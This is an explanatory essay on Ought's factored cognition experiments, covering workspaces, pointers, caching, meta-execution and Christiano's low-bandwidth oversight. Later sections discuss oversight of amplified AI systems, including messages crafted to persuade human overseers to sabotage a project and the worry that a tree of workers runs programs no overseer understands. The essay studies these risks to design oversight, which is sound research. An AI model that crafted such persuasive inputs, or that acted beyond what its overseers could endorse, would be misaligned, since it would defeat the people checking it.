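# How Examples Pass Through Short Messages and Pointers in Factored Cognition Experiments

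## Background: dividing a problem among people who each see a small part

Factored cognition means splitting a complex problem into small, mostly independent tasks and giving each one to a worker who doesn't see the whole problem. The worker may be a person or, in later versions, an instance of a language model. The nonprofit research group Ought tested this with people between 2018 and 2020. Its founder, Andreas Stuhlmüller, was a former researcher at Stanford's Computation and Cognition lab. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that gave Ought an early grant, described the group's goal as using machine learning for deliberation in a scalable way. According to Ought's *Scalable mechanisms for solving cognitive tasks*, "scalable" means that adding more hours of human work, or better machine learning components, should reliably produce a better answer.

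Ought's project page, *Factored Cognition*, includes a thought experiment about someone who has 15 minutes and a computer to answer a question. They can look things up and do sums, but if the question concerns a branch of physics they have never heard of, they will run out of time before they have learned enough to answer. If they could hand up to 100 tasks to copies of themselves, who also get 15 minutes each but work so fast that their answers arrive immediately, that would add 25 hours of thinking. If every copy could call on 100 more, the total would pass 2,500 hours, though nobody would have thought for more than 15 minutes. The issue is whether the person could then answer the physics question.

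In the spring of 2018, Stuhlmüller presented the project for Ought and asked whether such a system could match the ability of one person working over time, for essentially all important tasks. He also asked whether a large enough system could beat every other systematic way of solving problems. A person who works at something for weeks learns a good deal from the cases they meet along the way. Workers who have only minutes each and no shared memory can't learn this way, so to match that person they need to get the benefit of the cases by some other route.

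### Workspaces, trees and budgets

Each worker sees a workspace containing a question, room for notes, any sub-questions the worker has asked and their answers, and a place for the reply. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, a design paper from March 2018, illustrates the workspace with the question "What is 351 * 5019?"

The worker who gets this question splits the multiplication, 351 * 5019, into parts. She asks "What is 300 * 5019?", and a second worker, whose workspace contains only that line, replies 1,505,700. She asks for 50 * 5019, and a third worker replies 250,950. That leaves one more 5,019, so she asks a fourth worker to add 1,505,700, 250,950 and 5,019. The fourth worker replies 1,761,669, and she sends that as her answer. The fourth worker sees only three numbers to add and can't tell that they came from a multiplication.

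Any of the helpers could have split their own question into sub-questions too. The resulting structure, a question with its sub-questions and their sub-questions below it, is the tree. Without a limit it could grow forever, so each workspace has a budget. In the design paper, the budget is a number of calls to workers. A worker who asks a sub-question sets the maximum number of calls it may use, and the system later deducts the number it used from her own budget. With a budget of ten, for instance, she might allow three calls for 300 * 5019; if the helper answers unaided, which uses one call, she has nine left. The web app that Ought used for its group sessions budgeted time instead, according to a progress report (Ought, 2018). A worker could use the time for her own thinking or give some of it to a sub-question.

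The design paper also considers arranging workers in a chain instead of a tree. It writes the chain as `H(x, 0, H(x, 1, H(x, 2, "init")))`, where `H` is a human with 15 minutes, `x` is the task and the number is how many calls remain. The innermost call comes first, so the first worker gets the task and a blank starting point and produces a partial answer. The second worker improves it, and the third finishes it. Each worker can leave notes for the next if they are short enough to write and read in the time available.

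If a worker's clock stops while she waits for answers to her sub-questions, she gets extra thinking time that nobody has counted. Ought preferred to stop the clock but have a different person read the workspace and carry on once the answer arrived. This loses whatever the first worker had understood but not written down. The paper called the loss "probably acceptable" as long as workers could add notes.

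A worker boundary is the point where one worker's task ends and another's begins, and only explicit messages cross it. Each sub-question is separated from its parent question by a worker boundary. With replacement workers, there is also a boundary within a single workspace, between asking a question and receiving the answer. This hardly matters for arithmetic, because 250,950 means the same to every reader, but it matters a great deal when the first worker has used her time to develop an intuition that she may struggle to put into a message.

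### Why Ought isolated the workers

The main motive was training data. A program learning to play Go can use records of human games, each with a clear winner, but deliberation comes with neither records nor clear outcomes. The only concrete way Ought knew of to teach a machine to deliberate was to record people deliberating through explicit actions in narrow contexts. Each record pairs what a worker saw with what the worker did. A system can reuse the action when an identical workspace appears, and a learned model can try to predict the action for a similar one. This work was part of iterated distillation and amplification, a larger plan by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano in which a model learns to imitate a person who has assistants, copies of the model then serve as the assistants, and the cycle repeats.

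Records of this kind are only useful if they are complete. Suppose one person spends a week on a problem. By Friday they are acting on a picture that they have built up since Monday, and a recording of Friday's screen will not explain Friday's decisions. If the system shows each workspace to a different person for a short time, then, as Stuhlmüller put it in the talk for Ought, there is "no unobserved latent state" that builds up. Everything that one worker's effort contributes to the next has to pass through a message, where others can read it. He saw a safety benefit in this, since a bad outcome would have to come about through a series of steps each of which a person had endorsed. He added that this was far from a guarantee. (Keeping the messages short had a security motive of its own, to do with harmful inputs.)

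Workers bring general knowledge, such as how to read and add, to every workspace. The boundary between workers cuts off only what someone has learned from the problem at hand. Stuhlmüller expected that the system would eventually have to rely less even on this general knowledge if it was to exceed its human members. He gave the example of judging whether two sentences contradict each other, which people can do directly, but only in languages that at least one worker speaks.

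So the design removes hidden understanding on purpose, which is a problem for tasks where that understanding is most of what makes a person good at them.

### Knowledge that comes from examples

A freelance writer wants to sell an article to a magazine. The guidelines ask for lively, well-reported pieces, which doesn't help her, so she reads thirty articles that the editor has accepted. Afterward, she can tell fairly well which of her own drafts would suit the magazine. If someone asks her for the rule, she can say that the openings are plain and the author is rarely the hero, but she knows that these remarks don't fully describe what the editor accepts. She has example-based knowledge, which a person gains from seeing cases and may be unable to state as a rule.

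Stuhlmüller identified work of this sort as a hard case from the start. In the talk for Ought, he described a problem from halfway through a mathematics textbook. A normal reader reaches it after solving many easier problems and building up concepts and rules of thumb. A worker who opens the book at that page, with 15 minutes to work, has none of them. He made a similar point about checking politicians' claims, where people seem to adjust an inner model bit by bit, using rules of thumb that they find hard to put into words. For the textbook, he proposed that workers write out the implicit knowledge in full by translating the relevant passages into large, detailed structures of meaning that others could query. He said it wasn't clear to him how to do this, and he noted that the proposal resembled an older tradition in artificial intelligence, which had tried to write knowledge down explicitly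 and failed. He thought Ought's approach differed because it could plan enormous computations, since a trained model would eventually approximate the result without anyone carrying out the steps.

When the magazine problem is divided among isolated workers, thirty people each read one accepted article, and a thirty-first has to judge the draft. An article can reach that last person in three ways.

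The shortest way to pass on an article is to summarize it. A reader might write one line, such as "personal essay about a flooded town, dry tone, ends without a moral". But the reader has seen only one article and can't know which of its features the other twenty-nine share. The ending may be typical of the magazine and the tone an accident. To choose what to report, the reader needs some of the knowledge that the report is meant to supply, and the recipient can't tell what the summary left out.

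Quotation keeps the author's own words, so the last worker can form an impression of the prose directly, although someone else chose the passage. Two sentences can be enough to show a dry tone, but the last worker would need the whole piece to see that its main fact doesn't appear until the final page.

The remaining way is to send a pointer, a short label such as #1 that stands for content the worker has not yet seen, and let her open the article piece by piece. This loses none of the text, but reading thirty articles in full would take the last worker hours, which the arrangement exists to avoid. She can open a few fragments herself and delegate the rest, and her helpers then have to tell her what they found. They can send back pointers too, but a pointer gives access to an example without conveying what a person would have learned by reading it, so someone eventually has to say what the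 pieces amount to in a summary or a quotation.

### From design papers to language models

Two apps followed the design papers of March 2018. Mosaic was a web app for building trees of questions, and Patchwork was a command-line program that Ought intended as a sounder foundation for later versions. Ought reported that, as of July, the only trials had been informal ones in which one person worked alone in Mosaic. Such trials are a weak test of worker boundaries, because a person who writes every sub-question remembers all the others.

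Ought began running group sessions late in 2018 and held seven over two months. Each lasted an hour and had seven to ten participants, and nearly all used reading comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college admission test. In a separate app, Relay, people took turns working on programming puzzles, with ten minutes each. Ought described these experiments as exploratory, meant to teach the group how to run them before anyone drew conclusions about factored cognition itself. Most of the reading sessions gave workers 90 seconds per workspace, which made them frantic, and Ought came to favour a message limit, which caps the number of characters a worker may read or write, for example at 400.

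In March 2019 the group moved from factored generation, in which workers divide the labour of producing an answer, to factored evaluation, in which they divide the labour of checking answers that experts supply. Ought (2019) gave several reasons in the October progress report *What we do and why*, including that checking is often easier than solving and that generation needed extremely large trees for any task of interest. The experts in these experiments have read a text that the judge hasn't. Stuhlmüller explained in a June 2019 talk that this gap in knowledge was deliberately created to stand in for a real one, such as the gap between a patient and a surgeon or between a person and a machine that knows more. By October the judges could read at most 650 characters, and one of the two experts was trying to mislead them.

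The move from factored generation to factored evaluation considerably changed how examples are passed. Factored generation doesn't require anyone to have seen the whole text, but in factored evaluation two people have. The open question is how much of what they learned from it they can convey to someone who may read only a few lines.

Ought later said that it ended the factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019. In January 2020 Ought (2020) published the most carefully measured of them, *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, in which judges used short quotes to assess claims about film reviews. The group then built Elicit, which was first a tool for forecasters and later a research assistant. When Ought (2020) announced in October 2020 that it was turning to forecasting, it still counted factored cognition among the "unproven approaches" to using machines to help with hard questions.

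Language models gradually replaced the workers. In 2019, Ought tried using the early model GPT-2 to break questions into sub-questions. In October 2022, it released the Interactive Composition Explorer (Ought, 2022), a library for writing programs that combine many calls to a language model, along with a tutorial. The tutorial's chapter *Factored Cognition* keeps the 2018 definition almost word for word and calls programs that describe how to break down a task "recipes". A year later, Elicit became a separate company and took most of Ought's staff, and Ought (2023) expected its own operations to be minimal for the next few years.

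Ought's published reports describe no experiment designed to test the passing of examples. Ought's *Updates*, which lists the group's announcements from 2018 to 2023, links to work on reading comprehension, programming puzzles and arguments about reviews. In that work, Ought did not compare the results of giving some workers summaries, others quotations and others pointers to the same examples. Ought also had internal notes, including some on how pointers should behave, which it offered to share with interested people but did not publish, so the public record may be incomplete.

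The evidence is therefore indirect. Some of Ought's tasks happened to need knowledge from examples, or the effect of a whole passage, and how they failed is informative. Theoretical arguments about what a short message can carry don't depend on how any session turned out. Later experiments, with people and with language models, required participants to pass on what they had seen, though mostly for other purposes and under other limits. Ought's sessions are especially hard to interpret. In Ought's *AMA*, a 2022 question-and-answer session, the team recalled that choosing the right task had felt about as hard as choosing the right mechanism. When an experiment failed, it was hard to know whether the mechanism didn't work or a simpler task would have tested it more fairly. A failure on a task that needed examples may thus have had little to do with the examples.

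## How pointers let a worker handle content they have not read

Without pointers, whatever one worker tells another has to fit into the text of a question or an answer. Ought pointed out in its March 2018 design paper that such a system couldn't even sort a list of a million items, because nobody could get the list to the first worker. A book is also too long to send, and an essay that one worker has asked another to write is too long to send back. Pointers remove this limit by letting a worker send, receive and ask about things she hasn't looked at, though that leaves open how much she can do with an example she hasn't looked at.

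### Nested messages

Pointers come from messages that contain other messages. In the multiplication of 351 by 5019, the first worker asked for 300 * 5019 in plain text. She could instead have put square brackets around the numbers and asked "What is [300] * [5019]?" The next worker would then see "What is #1 * #2?", where #1 and #2 are pointers to the numbers. If he types a command to view #2, 5019 appears in his workspace. He can also leave a pointer closed and use it in a question of his own, such as "Is #1 equal to 1?" Someone has to open #1 to answer that, but it can be another worker. If the answer were yes, he could reply with #2 and finish the multiplication without having seen either number.

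Mosaic, the web app, began turning bracketed text into pointers automatically, according to Ought's *Foundations*, a progress report from the end of 2018. Patchwork, the command-line program, tracked more strictly what each worker had opened. Its documentation, Ought's *Patchwork*, lists four actions a worker can take: ask a sub-question, rewrite her notes, unlock a pointer or reply. Her own sub-questions stay visible, but the answers arrive locked, and she has to unlock an answer to read it. She can put the locked answer to one question into a second question, and the answer to that into a third, and wait only when she unlocks the last one.

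Ought saw a weakness in passing on answers unread. If the first helper fails, the next may receive the question "What is 7 * [I can't answer that question]?" An unread answer can also be wrong in less obvious ways. If a worker asks for a typical article from the magazine, gets back #4, and passes it on unopened, she can't know whether the helper chose well. The next person can't tell either if #4 is the only article he opens.

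### A book as a chain of sentences

For longer texts, Ought gave the example of a worker who has to summarize a book, #1. She opens #1 and finds the first sentence of Ayn Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged*, "Who is John Galt?", and a pointer, #2, to the rest of the book. Opening #2 gives her the next sentence and another pointer, #3. Programmers call this a linked list, in which each item holds a piece of content and a pointer to whatever follows. After opening three pointers, she has read three sentences and holds #4, which stands for the remaining thousand pages or so.

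The example stops before she writes her reply. She could ask a helper to summarize #4, which is the same question she received but about a slightly shorter book, and then combine the helper's summary with her three sentences. If every helper does the same, somebody reads each sentence of the novel. But the summary of the last chapter has to pass back through thousands of people, each of whom decides what to keep after reading only three sentences of the novel.

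The book could also be stored as a list of chapters, each a list of pages, instead of as a single chain. There would then be far fewer people between the last chapter and the final summary. Whoever stores the examples therefore decides which parts a worker can easily open together. If the magazine's thirty articles are stored as thirty chains of sentences, anyone who wants to compare the endings must first follow every chain to its end.

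Ought observed that a page with arrows for turning forward and back could serve as a pointer in place of a label. Ought wanted the content behind a pointer never to change, because a worker's only duty was to "return what is most helpful to the agent that instantiated you", meaning whoever asked the question. If one worker could rewrite the book while others read it, her actions would affect people who had asked her nothing, and it would be much less clear what she should do.

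### Asking a follow-up question

Someone who has read an article may have noticed more than she reported, so it is useful to be able to ask her more questions. The design paper allows this with pointers to agents, which stand for a worker instead of a text. The pointer @1 stands for a worker who hasn't yet received any message. Someone asks @1 "What is the size of a football field?" and gets back the answer, 4,351 square meters for American football, and a new pointer, @2, which stands for the same worker after that exchange. The worker at @2 can therefore understand the question "What about a soccer field?", and asking it returns the answer 7,140 square meters and another pointer, @3. All three pointers stay available. Anyone who holds @2 can ask it ten different follow-up questions, and no question affects the others.

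A person can't return to an earlier state in this way, as a program can. Ought therefore used the same arrangement as for workers who wait on a sub-question, in which a different person reads the workspace and continues. It relied on the workspace to put the new worker in a state roughly comparable to the first worker's. This works in the football field example, because the workspace shows that the first worker looked up the length of the field, and the new worker can look up the length of a soccer field.

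In the magazine example, the follow-up question might be "Would this draft have suited the same editor?" The person who receives it has the first reader's notes and a pointer to the article, but not her impression of it. He can open the article and form his own impression, but he could have done that with the pointer alone. *Networks of Workspaces*, Ought's plan for the system it meant to build first, has no agent pointers, partly because individual workers have too little time to build up much internal state. That is reasonable for arithmetic, but for example-based knowledge, a reader's state after 15 minutes with an article may be the most useful thing she has.

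The planned system had editable, persistent workspaces instead. Each workspace starts with a null answer such as "I don't know", which later workers gradually improve. When someone changes a sub-question or an answer, the software marks the connected workspaces as stale so that others will look at them again. This would help with one problem of summaries, which is that a reader of one article can't know which features matter. Someone would still have to realize that the endings matter, but she could then edit the question that went to all thirty readers, and each of their workspaces would come up for revision.

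### Hiding the task itself

In the setups so far, the worker at least reads her own question. Meta-execution, an idea Ought took from Christiano, hides the question too. Whenever a worker would normally look at a workspace and choose an action, the system instead asks a separate tree of workers, "What action should we take in context #1?" Here #1 points to the entire workspace, which is divided into nested pieces. In Ought's illustration, anyone who opens #1 learns only that the question starts with the word #2 and continues with the words #3. Opening #2 gives a first letter, #4, and a list of remaining letters, #5. The letter behind #4 is "R", and the next letter is "e".

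Meta-execution had two motives. First, an action that someone chooses without reading the whole workspace can be reused in many workspaces. Second, a text that would make a worker malfunction if she read it all at once might do no harm if many workers examine it in fragments. Low-bandwidth oversight, in which each overseer may see only inputs from a small, fixed set of possible messages, is based on the same idea. Ought still postponed meta-execution because, for a long time, deciding on each ordinary action would have taken a large amount of work, and that work would have depended on a basic system that already ran well.

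Meta-execution works especially badly for examples that are valuable because of their effect on a reader. If workers receive an opening sentence as separate letters, none of them can respond to its dry tone. They could establish that the sentence has nine words and no adjectives, but someone would then need a rule connecting those facts to dryness, and example-based knowledge rarely includes such a rule.

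### Reusing an action

Pointers also save work by making caching, the reuse of a recorded action when an identical workspace appears, far more effective. Patchwork reused actions on the assumption that a human is a pure function, who always takes the same action in the same workspace. Two workspaces that differ only in what is behind a closed pointer look the same, so an action that a worker chose without opening the pointer can be reused for any content behind it.

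In an example from Ought, a worker answers the question "What is the length of list #1?" without opening #1. She asks whether #1 is empty and reads the answer, "no". She asks for the remainder of the list, which is everything after the first item, and gets #2. She asks for the length of #2 and gets #3, which she doesn't open. Then she asks "What is 1 + #3?", gets #4, and sends #4 as her reply. In another case, the list is empty and the worker replies 0.

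These two workspaces are enough for a list of any length. Take the list "rain, snow, hail". It isn't empty, so the system repeats the first worker's actions and soon has to find the length of "snow, hail". In the new workspace this list has the label #1, so the question looks just like the original one, and the system repeats the same actions again. The same happens with "hail" alone. At last it reaches the empty list and answers 0, and adding one at each step on the way back gives 1, 2 and finally 3. In Haskell, a programming language, the same procedure takes two lines:

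```
length []             = 0
length (first : rest) = 1 + length rest
```

The first worker's recorded actions are general because she learned only that the list was not empty. If she had opened #1, counted three words and replied 3, her answer would have been correct and quicker, but the system could have reused it only for a list of exactly those three words. Some helpers do have to read more, such as whoever adds 1 to #3, who needs to know what number #3 is. For this reason, Ought described the two workspaces as capturing the high-level structure of the algorithm.

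Anything a worker can see makes reuse rarer, even if it is irrelevant to her task. Patchwork's programmers expected budgets to cause this problem, because two workspaces that show different remaining budgets don't match, even if the worker would do the same thing in both. They considered rounding the visible budget to the nearest power of ten, or hiding it behind its own pointer.

Ought ran its group sessions with people in Mosaic, which had pointers but no automation (Ought 2018, July update), so caching played no part in them.

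### Two lambda terms

Derek Elkins, a programmer at Ought, took the idea further in Affable, the successor to Patchwork. Elkins wanted to verify that a finite number of human actions could automate any computation, and tested this with the lambda calculus, a tiny formal language in which everything is a function. Every expression is a variable, a function, or an application of one expression to another. For example, λx.x is the function that returns its input unchanged, and writing one term after another means applying the first to the second.

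The question was "What does [expression] evaluate to?" Elkins answered it by acting out, in questions and answers, a standard procedure called the CEK machine. The machine keeps track of the piece of the expression it is working on, the values of the variables so far, and what remains to be done afterward. Elkins did this for two terms:

```
(λx.x)(λy.y)
(λx.λy.x)(λw.w)(λz.z)
```

The first term applies a function that returns its input unchanged to another such function, so the result is λy.y. In the second, λx.λy.x takes two inputs and returns the first, so the result is λw.w. Ought reported that after these two terms, Affable evaluated all later ones without human help. The later terms included exponentiation, with the numbers written as functions, and terms that loop forever. Affable could print its stored actions as fairly readable Haskell code, and Elkins read the code to check that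 the program had learned the right thing.

Two terms were probably enough because together they cover every case the procedure has to distinguish. The first term contains all three kinds of expression. In the second, when the machine looks up x, the latest recorded value belongs to y, so the machine has to skip that value and search further back. A term with a thousand parts takes many more steps of the same kinds.

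Ought had also written that, without meta-execution, caching could never fully automate responses in new contexts. The Affable result is compatible with this, because a term that nobody has evaluated before doesn't create a new context for the worker. She still sees "What does #1 evaluate to?" in her workspace. But a question about why a character in a novel betrayed her brother has new wording, so no stored action matches it.

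In the list and lambda-term examples, the worker could act on form alone. The right next step for a list depends on whether it is empty, not on whether it contains weather words or surnames. In the magazine example, she can't judge whether a draft suits the editor without opening the draft and the thirty accepted articles, because the answer depends on their contents. Once she opens them, her judgment applies only to that draft and those articles, so a cache can't reuse it for the next draft. Predicting what she would decide about the next draft would require a learned model.

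Ought's work with GPT-2 in 2019 suggests how hard such prediction was then. The group trained the model to copy the way people break down numerical questions. For example, to estimate how many cells there are in an adult frog of a certain tiny species, a person divides the frog's volume by the volume of a cell. The model could learn from Ought's examples only after the group put them into a rigid format, with the quantities on separate lines and a formula below. On questions set aside for checking, the model's steps matched people's 15% of the time. Choosing those two quantities takes some knowledge of frogs and cells, and nobody can choose them if the question's mention of the frog is hidden behind a closed pointer. GPT-2 was a weak model, however, and Ought took the result as slight evidence in favor of the approach.

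### Running an algorithm and finding one

Together, recursion and pointers make the system computationally universal, meaning it can run any algorithm. Ought argued for this by comparing the system with existing models of computation. It works much like the programming language Scheme, and a well-known textbook contains a short Scheme program that interprets Scheme, so workers could probably carry out that program by asking each other questions. They could also act as a Turing machine, the simple device that mathematicians use to define computation. It moves along a tape of symbols, reading and writing one symbol at a time according to a table of rules. Each worker would perform a single step, seeing only the current place on the tape and a pointer to the rest on either side.

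So a tree of workers can in principle do with the thirty articles whatever a computer program could do with them. It could even run a program that learns from examples. In his talk for Ought, Stuhlmüller said that if the system fails at some problem, it will be because the workers can't come up with the necessary program by combining short tasks, not because the system can't run it. Ought's worked examples give little evidence about whether workers can come up with such programs, because the workers in them wrote down procedures they had learned elsewhere, over much longer than 15 minutes. The worker who measured the list already knew how to count one, and Elkins already knew the CEK machine.

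Even if the workers found such a program, they might not understand what it was doing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, made this argument in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*. He used the Chinese Room, a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, in which a person who knows no Chinese answers notes in Chinese by following written rules. The room seems to outsiders to understand Chinese, but Yudkowsky remarked that the person inside can't express their own taste in restaurant orders. In the same way, if a large group of workers understands something that no single worker does, the workers' good intentions don't automatically govern what the group does with it. Yudkowsky couldn't see how a large number of "not-so-bright" agents would produce a powerful understanding except by running a program that they didn't understand.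 Christiano replied that his argument that the whole would be safe didn't rest on its being made of safe parts.

So in the magazine example, a tree running a learning program might judge drafts well even though none of its workers had any sense of what the editor likes. The writer might be satisfied with that, but it would undercut the safety benefit Stuhlmüller had hoped for. Each worker would have endorsed her own small step, as the person in the room does, but nobody would be in a position to endorse the verdict.

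### Access and understanding

Pointers alone are not enough for the workers to notice the pattern themselves. Suppose the last worker holds #1, a list of the thirty accepted articles, which gives her access to their full text. She can ask for a different helper to read each article and answer the same question, such as "Is the author the hero?", and the thirty answers will fit on a few lines. If 27 answers are no, she has learned something about the editor without anyone having to read more than one article. But she learned it because she thought to ask about the hero, which the readers had no particular reason to mention otherwise.

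Someone has to see several articles side by side to notice a difference that nobody thought to ask about. A worker may spot one by reading two accepted articles and a rejected one, but the design leaves little room for this. Ought wanted the visible part of every workspace to have a fixed, finite size, and in early internal trials it asked participants not to expand too many pointers. Comparing the thirty articles two at a time would take 435 workspaces and would still miss some preferences. If the editor takes a personal essay about one time in ten, no pair of articles will show this, though a count would if someone asked for one.

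Workers can also delegate the search for a good question. In an example about how many dimes would fill a bathtub, a worker asks for a few ways to approach the task, receives a pointer to a list of five, and, without opening the list, asks for each approach to be tried. The magazine worker could likewise ask which features might set the editor's choices apart, then have helpers check each feature against the thirty articles, so she would not be limited to her own ideas. But the helper who lists the features must either guess from what he knows of magazines in general or open several articles to see what they share.

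Ought also had a device called reflection for problems that no single worker can see. A worker asks for a pointer to the whole tree of workspaces and has helpers examine it. The helpers might find, for instance, that several readers of different articles had noted the same odd detail. But they would be working only from what people had written down. In Patchwork they couldn't tell for certain which pointers an earlier worker had opened, so they might not know which articles a judgment was based on.

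A large tree is also too big for one person to read, so the helpers have to study it in pieces. Ought suspected that this created a circular dependency. A system that could reason well about large computations could use that ability to fix its other faults, but it might not be able to reason that way until those faults were fixed. Ought saw this as a question to test by experiment. As computations grew, they might need reflection before they were large enough to carry it out, in which case, the group wrote, "we are in trouble". Reflection was part of a single prototype that Ought planned for the first half of 2019, and that October it reported completing parts of the plan.

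## Theoretical arguments about what short messages lose

Pointers let Ought show a worker pieces of text of any size, from a chapter to a single letter. Larger pieces are easier to understand, but they may do more harm. In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, William Saunders (2018) noticed that people discussing Christiano's plan had two kinds of overseer in mind. An overseer is the person whose decisions the system extends and learns to copy, and each worker in a tree plays this part. In high-bandwidth oversight, she has between 15 minutes and a day to read as much of the material as she can. In low-bandwidth oversight, she can read only messages from a small, fixed set, even when they answer her own sub-questions, and she has to pass on anything else unread.

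### Small inputs as protection

Christiano restricted the inputs to guard against attacks, meaning messages that make a worker stop cooperating. For example, a clever argument might persuade her to sabotage the project. Adding workers doesn't prevent this, because an argument that persuades one may persuade others like her, and the first to give in can pass it on. Christiano hoped that even the simplest attack would be more complex than the pieces workers need to see, so that dividing a harmful message would make it harmless.

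Christiano estimated how many messages people could check for attacks in advance. One person writing a new message every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, produces about 200,000 in a year, and ten people produce two million. He guessed that people deliberately looking for dangerous messages would find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as they would by sampling at random. Their two million messages would then reveal as many attacks as 20 million to two billion random ones. So he felt fairly safe relying on a set of 10^8 (100 million) messages. He felt unsafe with 10^30 and didn't know at what size in between attacks would begin to appear.

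Picking one message out of 10^8 takes about 27 bits (yes-or-no choices), and picking one out of 10^30 takes about 100. Saunders converted this range into 10 to 38 words of typical English, or 2 to 7 words if any word from a vocabulary of 10,000 may follow any other. The word counts for typical English are generous, because they assume only about 2.6 bits per word. Even so, the 400-character limit that Ought came to favour is well above the range. It allows about 70 words, which at 2.6 bits each is about 180 bits, or roughly 10^55 possible messages.

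By this measure, Ought's workers were high-bandwidth overseers, despite their small workspaces. Saunders thought researchers could still learn about low-bandwidth oversight from such experiments, because people who fail with large inputs will also fail with small ones. If people succeed with large inputs, researchers can try to divide each task further.

Converting the figures into a number of words can be misleading, because the restriction is on how many different messages there can be, and each can be any length. A worker could safely read a whole article if it belonged to a set of 10^8 articles that people had checked. The freelance writer's new draft can't be in such a set, because the set was fixed before she wrote it.

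Christiano also tried to calculate how much each sub-question has to leave out. Suppose someone picks questions at random, and μ(Q) is the probability of picking the question Q. He defined the complexity of Q as −log μ(Q), which makes a rare, highly specific question complex. Half the time, the person picks a question in two stages, by first picking some larger question and then picking one of its N sub-questions. If a sub-question Q′ could have come from any of the larger questions Q₁, Q₂ and so on, then

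```
μ(Q′) ≥ (μ(Q₁) + μ(Q₂) + ...) / 2N
```

Q′ is certain to be simpler than the question it actually came from if that question makes up less than 1/(2N) of the sum in brackets. With 16 sub-questions, the threshold is 1/32, so each sub-question has to drop about five bits of information about its parent. "When did [a] happen?" drops a lot, because someone might ask it to find out whether an event caused the Great Depression or whether it resulted from the Spanish flu. Christiano was sure that this wasn't the right definition of complexity and expected to find a better one. But any definition that serves his purpose will require messages to lose something at each worker boundary, because a sub-question that let its reader reconstruct the whole case could also carry whatever was harmful in it.

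### Replacing a worker with a table

If a worker can receive only 10^8 different inputs, someone could record her response to each one. Saunders pointed out that the resulting lookup table could then replace her. He argued that anyone who doubts that a large number of lookup tables could do some task should also doubt that low-bandwidth workers could do it.

A table of 10^8 entries is just about possible, since about 400 people could fill it in within a year at 30 seconds an entry. With 10^30 entries, the table exists only in principle, because a machine that filled in a billion entries a second would need 30 trillion years. If the worker doesn't always respond to an input the same way, the table can list several responses and how often she gives each.

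In the magazine example, a reader develops a sense of what the editor likes by reading thirty articles, and she applies it when she reads a draft. No entry in the table has thirty articles and a draft as its input, so no entry records what she would say about them. The table can hold her responses to phrases and short questions, but it omits any skill she shows only when she sees a whole case.

Saunders partly answered this in a later discussion. The restriction applies while the workers are on the job, but they can learn any amount beforehand. They could train for months or study a long manual, and their entries in the table would reflect it. An experienced magazine editor might recognize a certain kind of opening from ten words, and the table would preserve that. But if her skill is sensing that an article has held back its main fact for too long, she can't use it on ten words, however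 well trained she is. Someone else would have to describe the article's structure to her, and that person can't see the whole article either.

The argument also leaves open that the tree as a whole could succeed. A Turing machine can run any program from a small table of rules, and one of those programs might judge drafts very well. The argument only rules out judgment that comes from the workers' own feel for whole cases. Saunders concluded that under low-bandwidth oversight, people must first work out how to reason explicitly, and the machine then learns from that reasoning. This made him more nervous about whether the plan would work.

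### Translating a sentence in pieces

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who commented at length on Christiano's proposals, suggested translation as an example of a skill that the workers would lose. A translator has seen many English phrases with their French translations. Christiano described these as pairs (x, f(x)), from which she has learned to predict the translation f(x) of a new phrase x. She may be able to access this knowledge only by reading a phrase and seeing what comes to mind. In that case she can't divide the work into steps for other people, and if nobody is allowed to read the whole sentence, the knowledge goes unused.

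Christiano agreed, but proposed to keep dividing the work anyway. The translations would get worse, and after enough rounds of division the workers might know no French and be able only to recommend a dictionary. He thought this could be acceptable as long as the system learned to use outside knowledge, including that of human translators. An outside translator would read the whole sentence, and the workers would only have to decide how far they could safely rely on her. Similarly, the freelance writer's helpers could ask someone who used to work at the magazine.

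Wei Dai objected that this only moves the problem to the outside expert. If she receives large inputs, one of them may be an attack, and the system will then learn from a corrupted expert. If she receives small inputs, she can't use her skill any more than the workers could. Christiano had already granted that using outside knowledge means weighing its benefits against its risks, but he saw an advantage in keeping this problem separate from the training of the system itself. Somebody still has to see the whole sentence, but the separation seems to help, since a corrupted translator spoils translations, while a corrupted worker influences every later decision that the system copies from her.

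Christiano also thought that the workers could rebuild the skill by explicit search. Wei Dai gave him a subtly ambiguous sentence to try, which begins "Some of the undisciplined children in his class" and goes on to describe how briefly they could sit still. In Christiano's sketch, a worker who has to find the meaning considers every way of cutting the sentence in two, such as after "class". For each cut, she asks her helpers what each part could plausibly mean, and then how plausible each combination of meanings is. Her helpers do the same with their parts, and some of them search a database for sentences with a similar construction.

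The sentence has 20 words, so there are 19 places to cut it. If the workers cut every part in every possible way and never reuse an answer, they will ask for the meaning of a phrase more than a billion times (3^19). With reuse, 210 questions are enough, one for each stretch of consecutive words. Combining the meanings takes many more questions. Christiano said the tree would have to go a lot deeper to find the less obvious reading that Wei Dai had in mind.

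In this scheme, workers use past cases as data. No worker has a feel for the construction from having read thousands of sentences, but one can look up fifty of them and ask what they have in common. Wei Dai pointed out that this approach might be harder than the original task. Machines could already learn to translate from pairs of sentences, whereas the workers would need enough linguistics to explain how translation works. Linguistics might also be missing a concept, in which case every worker would make the same mistake. Training can adjust a neural network after a wrong translation without anyone diagnosing the error. It is less clear how a tree of workers could use a customer's complaint about a translation to work out which of their thousands of small judgments to change.

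Saunders suggested working backward from the corrected translation. At each workspace, someone would ask which answers from the level below should have been different, then repeat the question one level down. Christiano preferred to add the failure to a store of experience that the system consults for later decisions. He accepted that the system might learn some rules this way that work for no reason anyone can see, and that people would then need a separate argument that those rules were safe. This may be the best answer to the translation example, though it means explicit reasoning is no longer the only source of skill. The system would learn from cases much as a person does, and would be about as unable to explain the result.

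### From a picture down to a single pixel

Christiano became more confident after playing a game inspired by Geoffrey Irving, who was then working on debate at OpenAI. He describes three rounds of it in a comment that Saunders quotes. Two debaters have seen a picture, and a judge who hasn't must decide what it shows. One debater says it's a cat because it has pointy ears. If the other disputes this, the first makes a simpler claim, for instance that two lines meeting at 60 degrees separate the left ear from the background. They continue until they disagree about a single pixel, which the judge then looks at. Christiano believed the honest debater could win quite easily. He took this as strong evidence that a tree of workers could also identify the picture, by following the same claims in reverse, from the pixels up to the cat.

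OpenAI tested debate with a similar arrangement, in which debaters take turns revealing single pixels of an image to a judge who cannot see the rest of it. The full image represents information too large for a person to take in, and each pixel represents one point in a discussion.

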